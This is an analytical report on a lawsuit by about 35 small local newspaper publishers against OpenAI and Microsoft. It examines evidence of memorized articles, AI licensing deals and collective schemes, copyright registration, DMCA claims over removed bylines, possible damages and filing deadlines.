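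Although the old models have been withdrawn, researchers can still extract memorized text from commercial systems. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering long parts of copyrighted books from four of them. Cooper recounts how Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr obtained pieces of Times articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it (training it further) through a service that OpenAI sells. The publishers could try this with their own stories, but it takes expertise that a paper with six employees doesn't have.

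They would also need to be careful about which matches they counted as evidence. Cooper, who wrote the paper partly because prospective plaintiffs were asking about weak evidence, puts the usual minimum for a convincing match at 50 tokens. Shorter matches may be coincidence, because local news is full of phrases like "the board will meet at 7 p.m. on Tuesday". *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the results with similar text that wasn't in the training data. A newspaper could use the stories it published after the model was trained.

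If the test failed, the publishers would lack direct evidence of copying in the output, but OpenAI could still have used the articles, because models learn from far more text than they can reproduce.

The best information on how often ChatGPT copies text verbatim for ordinary users comes from the older cases. OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million conversations and found 24 instances of verbatim copying, PPC Land reported, and the experts for the Times and the Daily News found nearly the same rate. OpenAI used the figure again in October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The rate is extremely low, but if each of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users had one conversation a week, it would mean about 1,100 copied passages every week.

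In The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026), the news plaintiffs asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because OpenAI had failed to preserve other conversations. OpenAI also added a filter at some point to block this kind of copying. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those outputs could show a higher rate of copying.

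Even a rate several times higher would probably produce few instances from small papers. If the 24 instances came from the 10.8 million articles in the older cases, and ChatGPT repeated local articles equally often, the about 191,000 local articles in C4 would account for less than one instance in the whole sample. The New Hampshire company's 3,500 articles would account for less than a hundredth of an instance.

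Retrieval is much easier to check. The publishers allege that ChatGPT's search features copy or closely paraphrase their current stories, but they again cite other newspapers' tests of older versions and give no example of their own. An editor could ask ChatGPT about last night's council meeting and compare the answer with the paper's report, which costs nothing and needs no consultant. A few close matches would have made this part of the complaint much more convincing.

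## Why small papers have been left out of licensing deals

OpenAI already pays some publishers for the kind of article it allegedly took from the Valley News for nothing. Matthew Platkin, the publishers' lawyer, told Dudley that his clients are "not at the table on these issues". Dudley adds that AI companies have begun paying a few large papers and wire services but have left out small papers, which often provide the only reporting their towns get. Dudley argues that this reporting ought to be valuable to any company whose chatbot is supposed to know what is going on everywhere.

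AI companies pay for news, and small papers' articles are much like the ones they pay for, although any one paper has very few. The claim that small papers get no offers is fairly accurate for OpenAI but less so for other AI companies, some of which had programs that small publishers could join or apply to before the suit began.

### What AI companies have bought

Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing, had logged 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) counts only "more than 40" as of 26 November, so the two trackers evidently include different things. Most of the sums come from press reports not confirmed by both sides.

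The table shows some of the main deals, based mostly on Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) and the Columbia Journalism Review.

| Publisher | AI company | Date | Reported payment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | December 2023 | More than $10 million a year | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT |
| Financial Times | OpenAI | April 2024 | Undisclosed | Training, and summaries in ChatGPT |
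| News Corp | OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | Answers to users and product improvement |
| The Guardian | OpenAI | February 2025 | Undisclosed | Summaries and extracts in ChatGPT |
| The New York Times | Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training, and summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa |
| Gannett | Perplexity | July 2025 | Undisclosed, with a share of advertising revenue | Answers in Perplexity's search products |
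| Reach | Amazon | March 2026 | Depends on use | Amazon's Nova model and Alexa's answers |
| News Corp | Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Archive articles and retrieval of new ones |

Two more deals followed at the end of November 2026. Davies (2026) reported a multi-year agreement between Condé Nast and Meta in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. In *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, Scire (2026) reported Apple's announcement that it would pay publishers for past and current reporting in Siri's answers. Apple's budget may run to nine figures, according to iClarified's *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for Siri AI News Access [Report]* (2026).

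Kelly finds that fewer deals now cover training, and several recent ones pay only for showing current articles in answers. This is awkward for the local publishers, whose suit is mostly about training. Buyers increasingly want current reporting, such as a story on Monday night's council meeting, rather than old coverage of a zoning dispute from twenty years ago. A paper that still sends a reporter to the meeting has something to sell, but it may have more trouble each year finding a buyer for its archive.

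All the sellers in the table are large companies, but not all the news they sell is national. Gannett's agreement with Perplexity covers more than 200 local titles as well as USA Today, and its deal with Meta also includes local papers. AI companies will evidently license local journalism when a single deal covers hundreds of papers. By that standard, Ogden and CherryRoad would be plausible sellers but the Rye Record would not.

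Large publishers aren't guaranteed a deal with OpenAI either. Gannett, now called USA Today Co, has agreements with other AI companies but sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. The Seattle Times and Newsday, both big regional papers, had sued a few weeks earlier. OpenAI has so few partners that most of the American press is left out, not just small papers.

### Why a small paper rarely gets an offer

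Suppose an AI company paid $1 billion a year for all the text in C4, the public dataset in which the publishers' consultant counted their articles. That is about twenty times what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. If the company divided the money by token count, the 35 publishers would get roughly $830,000 between them. Ogden would receive about $455,000, the Valley News's publisher $15,000 and the Rye Record $760. Legal fees for an afternoon's review of the draft contract could use up the Rye Record's share.

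The buyer has costs too. It must find out which articles the paper owns, arrange to receive them, track their use and send payments. In an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its 'click-to-sign' publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar, a vice-president at Microsoft AI, said earlier licensing involved "a lot of friction" and little trust, and could not scale.

Dividing by tokens probably undervalues small papers for retrieval. If the Valley News is the only outlet that covered a vote in Lebanon, New Hampshire, its story is worth more to someone asking about that vote than another account of a speech in Washington. But few people ask, and an AI company that can fetch the story free has little reason to pay. The paper could try to block the company's software. ChatGPT would then give worse answers about Lebanon, but OpenAI would lose very few subscribers as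 a result.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, similarly concludes that a publisher negotiating alone will always be at a disadvantage against much richer AI companies. Chinnappa, one of its interviewees, observed that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. There are exceptions in the United States, where OpenAI has several partners, and in India, where Tobitt reports that it recently signed the two largest newspaper groups, for perhaps $5 million and $3 million a year. Still, if OpenAI starts with the largest publishers in each country, it will take a long time to reach small papers like the Mountain Home News in Idaho.

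Negotiating costs can't fully explain why small papers have been left out, because OpenAI could sign one contract with thousands of them. In December 2023, the News/Media Alliance, a trade association then representing about 2,000 outlets in the United States and Canada, was discussing a framework for such a deal with OpenAI, according to techyes' *Here's how major media companies are handling OpenAI* (2023). The alliance has since announced agreements with two much smaller AI companies instead.

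Publishers have themselves made collective bargaining harder. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, IAC, which owned the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, tried to organise a coalition to negotiate AI licences, but it collapsed because the members' business interests conflicted. Dotdash Meredith then made its own deal with OpenAI. A large publisher can often do better by selling early and alone, and each one that does leaves the remaining group with less to offer. A newer coalition, SPUR, is trying to agree on common standards for AI licences, and the New York Times had joined by October 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Standard terms could eventually spare small papers some of the cost of negotiating their own.

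Timing is probably the biggest obstacle for small papers. If OpenAI copied their articles years ago, a licence for that training would give it nothing new except protection from a lawsuit. That protection is worth a great deal when the publisher is the New York Times, but almost nothing when the publisher has six employees and could hardly afford to sue. OpenAI also maintains that it needs no licence for training.

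A joint suit changes that calculation. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement, and Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion only after they sued. Folha is a leading national paper, so its success doesn't show that OpenAI would sign an agreement with the Rye Record. But a publisher with nothing else to offer a buyer may reasonably decide that a lawsuit is its best way to start a negotiation.

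### Schemes that small papers can join

Small papers have some ways to license their articles without negotiating separately. In March 2025 the News/Media Alliance agreed terms with ProRata that any Alliance member could accept. ProRata runs an AI search engine, Gist.ai. The company estimates how much each publisher's articles contributed to an answer and gives the publishers half of the revenue from that answer. More than 500 publications had signed with ProRata by June 2025, some through separate deals.

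A half share can still be a small payment, because it depends on how much the search engine earns. If Gist.ai made $1 million a year from its answers and divided half of it equally among 500 publications, each would get $1,000. The alliance's other agreement, made in March 2026, is with Bria, a company whose AI generates images. It lets the alliance's 2,200 members opt in to payments that depend on how often Bria's customers use their material. Bria was still developing the product when the alliance announced the deal.

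Microsoft's scheme matters more here because Microsoft is a defendant. In February 2026, four months before the Richner suit, it expanded its Publisher Content Marketplace, where Copilot was the first buyer. Microsoft Advertising's *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026) presents the marketplace as a source of sustainable revenue for publishers. According to Technology Record's *New Microsoft platform lets publishers set terms for AI content use*, publishers set their own prices and conditions, AI developers choose what to license, and payment depends on how developers use the articles and what the articles add to an answer.

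Microsoft developed the marketplace with the Associated Press, Condé Nast and USA Today, which don't represent small-town publishing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Publisher Content Marketplace* (2026) describes an early-stage project with a form for interested publishers, which a small paper could fill in. The right to set a price has limited value, since Copilot may be able to answer the same question from a television station's free website. A fee for future answers also wouldn't compensate anyone for past training.

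The most promising scheme opened after the publishers had sued. The Internet Licensing Collective is a publisher-led nonprofit whose first commercial partner is Yahoo's answer tool, Scout, according to November reports by Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, and Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*. An AI company can license all of its more than 3,000 participating media brands with a single contract, according to 久遠 (2026), in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*. This removes most of the negotiating cost that makes a separate contract with the Rye Record uneconomic.

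Payments depend on how much of an article the AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) quotes an example in which an article that only helps to check a fact may earn less than one that supplies detailed, credited election results. A local paper could do fairly well under such a formula when it is the only source for an answer, but only if people ask about its town.

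久遠 also cites an estimate by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could be worth 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. This looks far too optimistic. The complaint puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month, and 15% of that would be $3.6 billion a year, about seventy times the annual value of OpenAI's deal with News Corp. No AI company has shown any sign of paying at that rate.

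Another approach is to charge for each visit that software makes to a website. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began testing a "pay per crawl" service in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and an AI company must pay it before its crawler can get the page. Even a three-person newspaper can set a price without hiring a lawyer. But the service can't charge for copies made earlier, such as in 2019, and it depends on AI companies identifying their crawlers honestly and wanting the page enough to pay.

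The operators of these schemes have mostly published payment formulas rather than the amounts paid, so a small publisher can't easily tell whether joining would bring in enough to cover a reporter's salary or almost nothing. OpenAI is not among the buyers announced so far.

Apple's partnerships may reach a few local papers directly. Apple approached more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*. But the organisations Voorhees lists in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* include the BBC, CNN, Hearst and the Los Angeles Times, and none is as small as the Valley News.

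### Grants and free tools

OpenAI and Microsoft have also given money to local journalism without buying articles. In 2023, OpenAI pledged $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit newsrooms. The next year, the two companies committed up to $10 million, half of it in credits for their own products, to a programme run by the Lenfest Institute. Its first recipients included the Seattle Times and Newsday, which are both now suing OpenAI and Microsoft.

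Under a three-year agreement announced in January 2025, OpenAI paid for Axios to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, and ChatGPT could use Axios's journalism with credit and links. Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, said of such offers in Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*, "If that payment feels like it's a fair transaction price, you say yes." An existing newspaper in one of those cities might be less enthusiastic, because OpenAI's money helped a national company compete with it.

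Microsoft offers newsrooms free training and AI tools, including some for small and medium-sized minority-owned publishers. Its technology grants and discounts are for nonprofit newsrooms, which would exclude a commercial company like the Valley News's owner. These tools may well save an editor time, but a publisher that objects to unpaid copying won't regard free software as payment.

### Whether the publishers asked for a deal

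"Not at the table" could mean that OpenAI turned small publishers away, or that neither side approached the other. Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs say that they never allowed OpenAI or Microsoft to train on their articles, and that the companies denied them licensing fees. But in their factual allegations they don't mention any request for a licence, offer or refusal, and neither do the owners Dudley quotes.

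Most of the 35 publishers probably never asked for a licence. Any that had asked and been refused would have had good reason to say so in the complaint, although talks could have taken place in confidence. A company with three employees can hardly be blamed for not writing to OpenAI when it would likely get no reply, but Ogden and CherryRoad have less of an excuse.

Among larger newspapers, The New York Times negotiated with OpenAI for nine months before it sued. Alden's papers sued without trying to negotiate, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Major U.S. newspapers sue OpenAI, Microsoft for copyright infringement*. The law doesn't require a copyright owner to offer a licence before objecting to copying, so the plaintiffs' silence doesn't obviously harm their legal claims, though it does weaken the moral complaint that the AI companies shut them out.

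After the Seattle Times and Newsday sued in September, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the company was surprised and was "always happy to sit down and explore solutions", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*. In its statement to Dudley about the Richner suit, Microsoft said that the claims lacked merit and that it would defend itself vigorously. It did not offer to talk. Two press statements are weak evidence, but they fit Platkin's view of who gets invited to talk. The local publishers could test Microsoft's offer by asking for a meeting.

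### The bills that would have made platforms pay

Dudley blames technology firms and their allies for defeating federal and state bills that would have helped publishers get paid. Competitors who jointly fix a price risk breaking antitrust law, so newspapers can't agree to withhold their articles from Google until it pays all of them. The main federal bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have lifted that restriction for a limited period and let publishers negotiate as a group with the largest online platforms. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would have chosen between the two sides' final offers.

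The bill covered newspaper publishers with fewer than 1,500 full-time employees, which would have excluded the New York Times. All the Richner plaintiffs would have been small enough, though Ogden, with 1,400 employees, was just under the limit. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of the bill in 2022 and 2023. In December 2022 its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out after Meta threatened to remove news from Facebook. Neither the full Senate nor the House ever voted on it.

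Google and Meta opposed the bill, but so did digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge. One of the groups' concerns was that it would lead to charges for linking to web pages, which had always been free. Dudley's account leaves out this objection, which a person could share without sympathizing with Google.

California's Journalism Preservation Act would have required the largest platforms to pay news outlets a share of their advertising revenue, and the outlets to spend most of that money on journalists. The state Assembly passed it in June 2023. In April 2024 Google responded by removing links to California news sites for some users as a test. That August the bill's author, Buffy Wicks, dropped the bill in return for an agreement under which Google and the state would contribute to a journalism fund and an AI programme. The state later cut its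 first contribution from $30 million to $10 million.

Legislators wrote both bills with search engines and social networks in mind, and neither would probably have made OpenAI pay for training. The federal exemption might still have helped small papers now by letting them negotiate as a group with any AI company large enough to qualify. Without it, publishers who want to set a common price have to be careful about antitrust law, but they can still sue together.

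## How registration, damages and shared costs shaped the decision to sue together

Suing OpenAI alone costs far more than a local paper can afford. The New York Times had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court by July 2026, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, which took the figure from the Times's financial filings. The Valley News's publisher has about 120 employees, so the same bill would come to about $233,000 per employee.

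The $28 million includes spending on both the OpenAI case and a separate suit against the AI search company Perplexity. A.G. Sulzberger, the Times's publisher, has put the cost of the OpenAI case at more than $20 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT spent $20 million for its 1 lawsuit v. OpenAI* (2026). Meredith Kopit Levien, the company's chief executive, gave the same figure in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026), but for AI-related legal fees in general, so the exact split is unclear.

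The New York Times Company (2026) reported $4.2 million of these costs for the first quarter of 2026, or about $47,000 a day. *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* (久遠, 2026) reported another $3.8 million for the third quarter. The Times can afford this, since its operating profit that quarter was $121.9 million. John Byrne owns the online news sites Raw Story and AlterNet, and Nieman Lab (2024) reported that a suit like the Times's was out of reach for a publisher of his size, mainly because of the cost.

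### What the publishers share

If the 35 Richner publishers split a $28 million bill equally, each would owe $800,000, which the Rye Record couldn't pay either. Sharing costs therefore can't fully explain why small papers joined the suit, and the publishers must expect to spend much less than the Times did.

The small papers will probably save money because they sued late. The Times and the other early plaintiffs have already paid lawyers to question OpenAI's employees, inspect its training data and argue about fair use. Later plaintiffs in multidistrict litigation can usually get the evidence from earlier cases for far less than it cost to gather. If the Richner publishers agreed to a stay, as previous late plaintiffs did, their suit also costs them very little while they wait for Judge Stein's ruling. They share one law firm, one complaint and one technical consultant.

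Suing also gives a small publisher the right to demand evidence. In a court filing, Raw Story Media (2025) and AlterNet said that OpenAI had given them copies of their articles as they appear in its training sets. They got the copies through a case that a judge later dismissed. The local papers' consultant had to work from public imitations of OpenAI's data.

The publishers have not disclosed in their complaint how they pay Platkin LLP, and no fee agreement seems to be public. The most likely arrangement is a contingency fee, under which the firm takes a share of any award, often about a third, and gets nothing if the case fails. This would explain how companies with three or six employees could afford to join. It would also give the firm a reason to recruit many publishers with many articles, because the possible award grows much faster than the firm's workload.

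A publisher whose lawyers work on contingency can still owe money if it loses, because a judge in a copyright or DMCA case may order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. Judges seldom do this to a plaintiff with a reasonable claim, but OpenAI's lawyers are expensive, and even a small chance of having to pay their fees might deter the owner of a weekly from suing alone.

The publishers give up some freedom to settle by suing together. Under New York's professional rules, a law firm with several clients can't accept a joint settlement for them unless each client agrees in writing after learning the terms. The five publishers with registered works may well want a different deal from the other thirty, since the law treats their claims so differently.

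### Registration and its deadlines

Section 411 of the Copyright Act requires owners to register a work before suing, though an application refused by the Copyright Office also satisfies this rule. To get statutory damages or legal fees under Section 412, they must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publishing it.

Suppose the Valley News published a story on 1 March 2019 and OpenAI copied it that May. If the paper registered the story by the end of May, it could ask for statutory damages. If it registered the story in 2026, it could still sue, but it would have to prove its losses from the copying or OpenAI's profit from the story, and both would be tiny. Courts also tend to treat repeated copying of a work by the same company as one continuing infringement, so the paper still couldn't get statutory damages if OpenAI copied the story again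 in 2027.

Registering every story separately would be impractical for a newspaper, so the Copyright Office lets a publisher register a month of print issues with one application. The fee is $95, or $1,140 a year for one title. Online publishers had no such option in February 2024, when the first digital news sites sued OpenAI (Fortune, 2024). The Office created one that July, too late for articles that OpenAI had copied years earlier. A news website can now register a month of updates together for the same fee.

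But most of the Richner publishers print newspapers, so they could have used the monthly option even under the old rules. They presumably didn't think it was worth the money. Before AI, a local paper seldom had anyone to sue for copying its whole archive, and registration is expensive for a chain. CherryRoad would pay about $116,000 a year to register all of its roughly 102 outlets every month.

Registration differs even among the Valley News and its sister companies. The paper's publisher has registered works, as does H.S. Gere & Sons in Massachusetts, but the publisher of the Greenfield Recorder brings no infringement claim. The same article about the river valley may therefore have quite different legal value depending on which subsidiary published it.

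The five publishers with registered works don't give the registration dates in the infringement counts, though these matter a great deal under section 412. Richner Communications and its co-plaintiffs allege that the five put their print articles on their websites in substantially the same form. They probably included this because the registrations cover print issues, whereas OpenAI would have copied the web versions. A monthly registration also covers only articles that the publisher owns, which leaves out many freelance pieces.

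### A claim that needs no registration

The other thirty publishers rely on section 1202 of the DMCA, the ban on removing CMI, because they can use it without registering anything. Raw Story, AlterNet and The Intercept tried this approach against OpenAI in February 2024. The same lawyers wrote nearly identical complaints for them, but two judges in Manhattan disagreed about standing, the rule that a federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In November 2024 Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the Raw Story case, holding that removing CMI doesn't cause a publisher concrete injury unless the defendant also distributes the stripped article.

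Judge Jed Rakoff allowed The Intercept's case to continue, reasoning that it involved the same kind of harm courts have long recognised in copyright suits, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets* (2025) adds that Rakoff thought a publisher that loses control over how its work appears could face uncredited copying.

Stein sided with Rakoff on 4 April 2025, in the cases of the Times, the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting. The day before, McMahon had reached the opposite result when she refused to let Raw Story file an amended complaint. According to Raw Story Media, its amended CMI allegations were essentially the same as those of the Center, another small publisher, and the same lawyers had written both. Raw Story asked Stein to reconsider, but he declined that June, according to ChatGPT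 Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)*.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, settled the disagreement in the publishers' favour on 4 December 2026. It revived the case (Patton, 2026, *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*) by a 2–1 vote (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story (2026) wrote that the court had ordered the trial judge to allow an amended complaint. Judge Richard Wesley reasoned for the majority that OpenAI's alleged unauthorised copying of the articles while removing the CMI was enough of an injury. He left open whether removing CMI is an injury on its own.

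The ruling came more than five months after the Richner publishers sued. It helps them considerably because the Manhattan court has to follow it and they make the same allegation about how OpenAI built its datasets. The thirty unregistered publishers still can't sue OpenAI for copying their articles, but under the ruling that copying allows them to sue over the missing bylines.

Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm even if OpenAI had left the CMI in place. He has a point, since the owners of the local papers complain about unpaid use, and few would drop the suit if OpenAI restored their bylines in its training data. Still, Congress didn't require registration for a DMCA claim, and publishers can reasonably use that remedy even if they would have preferred a different one.

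#### What the publishers must prove about intent

Even with standing, the publishers can win only if they pass what the Second Circuit, in a ruling available from Law360, calls a double test of knowledge. They must show that OpenAI knew it was removing CMI without permission, and that it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would help or conceal infringement.

Stein has accepted such allegations from some publishers. In April 2025 he let the Daily News group and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue their removal claims against OpenAI but dismissed the Times's, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Stein also denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss a removal claim by the technology publisher Ziff Davis. He reasoned that OpenAI plausibly knew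 its users would infringe and that removing the CMI would make this easier, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

The Richner publishers' account of OpenAI's text-extraction tools closely follows allegations that had already worked for The Intercept, which are quoted in the ruling on FindLaw. It includes the same claim that OpenAI left out authors and titles for the sake of consistency.

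At this early stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true. At trial the publishers would need evidence, and a local paper may struggle to support Stein's theory about users, which depends on people getting infringing copies from ChatGPT. The older cases suggest that ChatGPT very rarely reproduces articles, least of all local ones. The publishers could argue instead that the removal concealed OpenAI's own copying. To support that argument, they would want an email or memo, which they might find in the evidence from the older cases.

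Law professor Dennis Crouch, writing in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), ranked claims over copyright management information (CMI) among the weakest copyright claims against AI companies. The Second Circuit has since removed the objection that defeated Raw Story, but the problem of intent remains.

#### Answers without bylines

The publishers also argue that OpenAI removes CMI when ChatGPT gives users text from an article without the byline. A September 2026 ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, makes this argument look weak. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because an AI coding tool produced code like theirs without credit. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held for the court that the tool creates a new work that never had CMI, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

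The Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed the result. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, described the programmers' suit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability. The concern is understandable, because awards are at least $2,500 per violation and a broad reading could make a company pay more for omitting a name than for copying a whole article.

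The Ninth Circuit's decision doesn't bind New York courts. It also didn't address whether removing copyright management information (CMI) from training data breaks the law, because the programmers had failed to preserve that argument. The local papers would lose little if Judge Stein followed the decision, since their better argument is about the training data.

Fair use is a bigger danger. In June 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar CMI claim by authors against Meta after ruling that its training on their books was fair use. He reasoned that if the training didn't infringe, Meta couldn't have removed the CMI to conceal infringement. A fair use ruling for OpenAI could defeat the thirty publishers' only claim, even though that claim isn't for infringement.

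### What 1,000 articles could be worth

If a newspaper proves that OpenAI copied 1,000 of its articles, its possible award depends heavily on when it registered them and on how the court counts works and violations. Statutory damages for infringement run from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For removing copyright management information (CMI), they run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation.

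| Situation | Lowest award | Highest award | What could reduce it to nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered in time, each article counted as a work | $750,000 | $150 million if willful, otherwise $30 million | Fair use, no proof that OpenAI copied the registered articles, or a late suit |
| Registered in time, counted as 250 newspaper issues | $187,500 | $37.5 million if willful, otherwise $7.5 million | The same |
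| Registered too late | No fixed sum | Proven losses and OpenAI's related profits | The same, or no measurable loss or profit |
| Unregistered, with one DMCA violation per article | $2.5 million | $25 million | No proof of removal or intent, a fair use ruling, or a late suit |

The third row shows why statutory damages matter so much. Under the earlier generous licensing assumption that an AI company pays $1 billion a year for all the text in C4, these 1,000 articles would earn about $4,300 a year. A lawyer would be unlikely to take a case against OpenAI for a share of $4,300, but the lowest statutory award for infringement is about 170 times that amount.

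The difference between the first two rows comes from a rule that all the parts of a compilation count as one work, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. But the Second Circuit looks at how the owner published the material. In a 2010 case it treated each music album as one work because the owners had issued it as a unit, and in 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had also sold individually. A newspaper that puts each story on its own web page can argue that its articles resemble those songs. In this example, winning that argument would quadruple the award.

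Oddly, the newspaper that never registered has a higher minimum than the one that registered properly, which makes the DMCA claim look attractive on paper. If OpenAI removed copyright management information from all of the roughly 191,000 local articles estimated to be in C4, the minimum would be about $478 million for the 35 publishers, including $8.75 million for Newspapers of New Hampshire. Platkin LLP's announcement in Insider NJ referred to "millions" of stolen articles, although the complaint alleges hundreds of thousands. Each additional million articles would add at least $2.5 billion in damages.

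These totals are much too optimistic. OpenAI has acknowledged using the text-extraction tools only on WebText, and the public imitation of that dataset has the equivalent of about 5,000 articles from the local publishers. At $2,500 each, they would bring $12.5 million, less than half of what the Times had spent on its AI suits. Newspapers of New Hampshire would get about $525,000 for its 210 articles, and the 14 publishers with no text in the imitation, including Richner Communications, might get nothing. OpenAI could also argue that one run of its software over a dataset was one violation, however many articles it processed. If a court agreed, it could award at most $25,000 for that run.

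The stronger evidence suggests that the DMCA claim is worth pursuing only if the publishers spend far less than the Times. It is still worth a good deal to a small company, because half a million dollars would pay several reporters for a couple of years, though legal fees would come out of it first.

The larger totals can influence a settlement even if no court would award them. OpenAI has to consider the chance, however small, that a jury counts one violation for every article in Common Crawl. One paper with 180 articles in C4, like the Rye Record, threatens OpenAI with at least $450,000 in damages, which the company could treat as a nuisance. The 35 together threaten it with about a thousand times that amount.

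### What registration was worth in the Anthropic settlement

The largest copyright settlement so far shows how much can depend on registration. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This was roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books, before lawyers' fees, split between authors and publishers. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the settlement was about the piracy.

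A book qualified only if it had a standard identifying number and its owner had registered it within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic downloaded the book, or within three months of publication. These conditions largely follow section 412. Many of the more than seven million files Anthropic had downloaded were duplicates or foreign books, but the list also excluded books that nobody had registered in time. Their owners received nothing but kept the right to sue separately.

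Statutory damages explain why Anthropic paid so much. The minimum of $750 per book would have been about $360 million in total, and the maximum for willful infringement about $72 billion. Anthropic paid four times the minimum rather than let a jury choose an amount in that range. It could afford the settlement, which was less than 0.2% of the $965 billion valuation reported by Free Speech Center.

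If OpenAI settled on Anthropic's terms and paid $3,000 per article, Newspapers of New Hampshire might get $10.5 million for its estimated 3,500 articles in C4, assuming it had registered all of them in time and each counted as a work. Thirty of the 35 publishers would get nothing, which must have made the DMCA claim more appealing to them.

The comparison has limits even for the five, because their articles were on their own websites, while Anthropic was at risk because of copies from a pirate library. The local publishers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft also copied articles from behind paywalls. If they can prove it, their case would look somewhat more like the authors' case against Anthropic, but their consultant's count doesn't separate paywalled articles from free ones.

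### Why they couldn't simply wait

A small publisher that waited for the Times to win before demanding the same terms risked missing the deadline to sue. A copyright owner has to sue within three years after a claim arises, and the same limit applies to DMCA claims. Filing a class action generally pauses the deadline for everyone in the proposed class, but the Times sued only for itself, so its suit didn't pause the deadline for the Valley News.

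Much of the copying that the local papers can best document happened in 2019 and 2020, far more than three years before they sued. They depend on the discovery rule, which courts in New York follow and which starts the three-year limit for suing when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that an owner who sues in time can recover damages for older infringements too.

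OpenAI and Microsoft have already used this defence against larger papers. It was their only ground for seeking dismissal of the direct infringement claims in the first news cases, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025). Judge Stein let the claims continue because the companies had not shown from the complaints alone that the newspapers knew, or should have known, about the copying more than three years before suing. The companies can raise the defence again with evidence.

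The Richner publishers sued later than the Times did, so their claims over the old copying are at greater risk of being ruled too late. That depends on which event should have alerted them to the copying.

| Event | Date | Three years later | Was 24 June 2026 in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper, which names Common Crawl | May 2020 | May 2023 | No |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 30 November 2025 | No |
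| The Washington Post lets readers search for websites in C4 | April 2023 | April 2026 | No, by about two months |
| The Times sues OpenAI and Microsoft | 27 December 2023 | 27 December 2026 | Yes |

The Washington Post's search tool is awkward for the publishers because it let anyone check whether a newspaper's website was in C4, the dataset in which their consultant later found most of their articles. But Google made C4, so an editor couldn't use the tool to learn what OpenAI had copied. It seems a lot to expect the owner of a six-person paper in Idaho to have read about the tool, used it and drawn the right conclusion about a different company.

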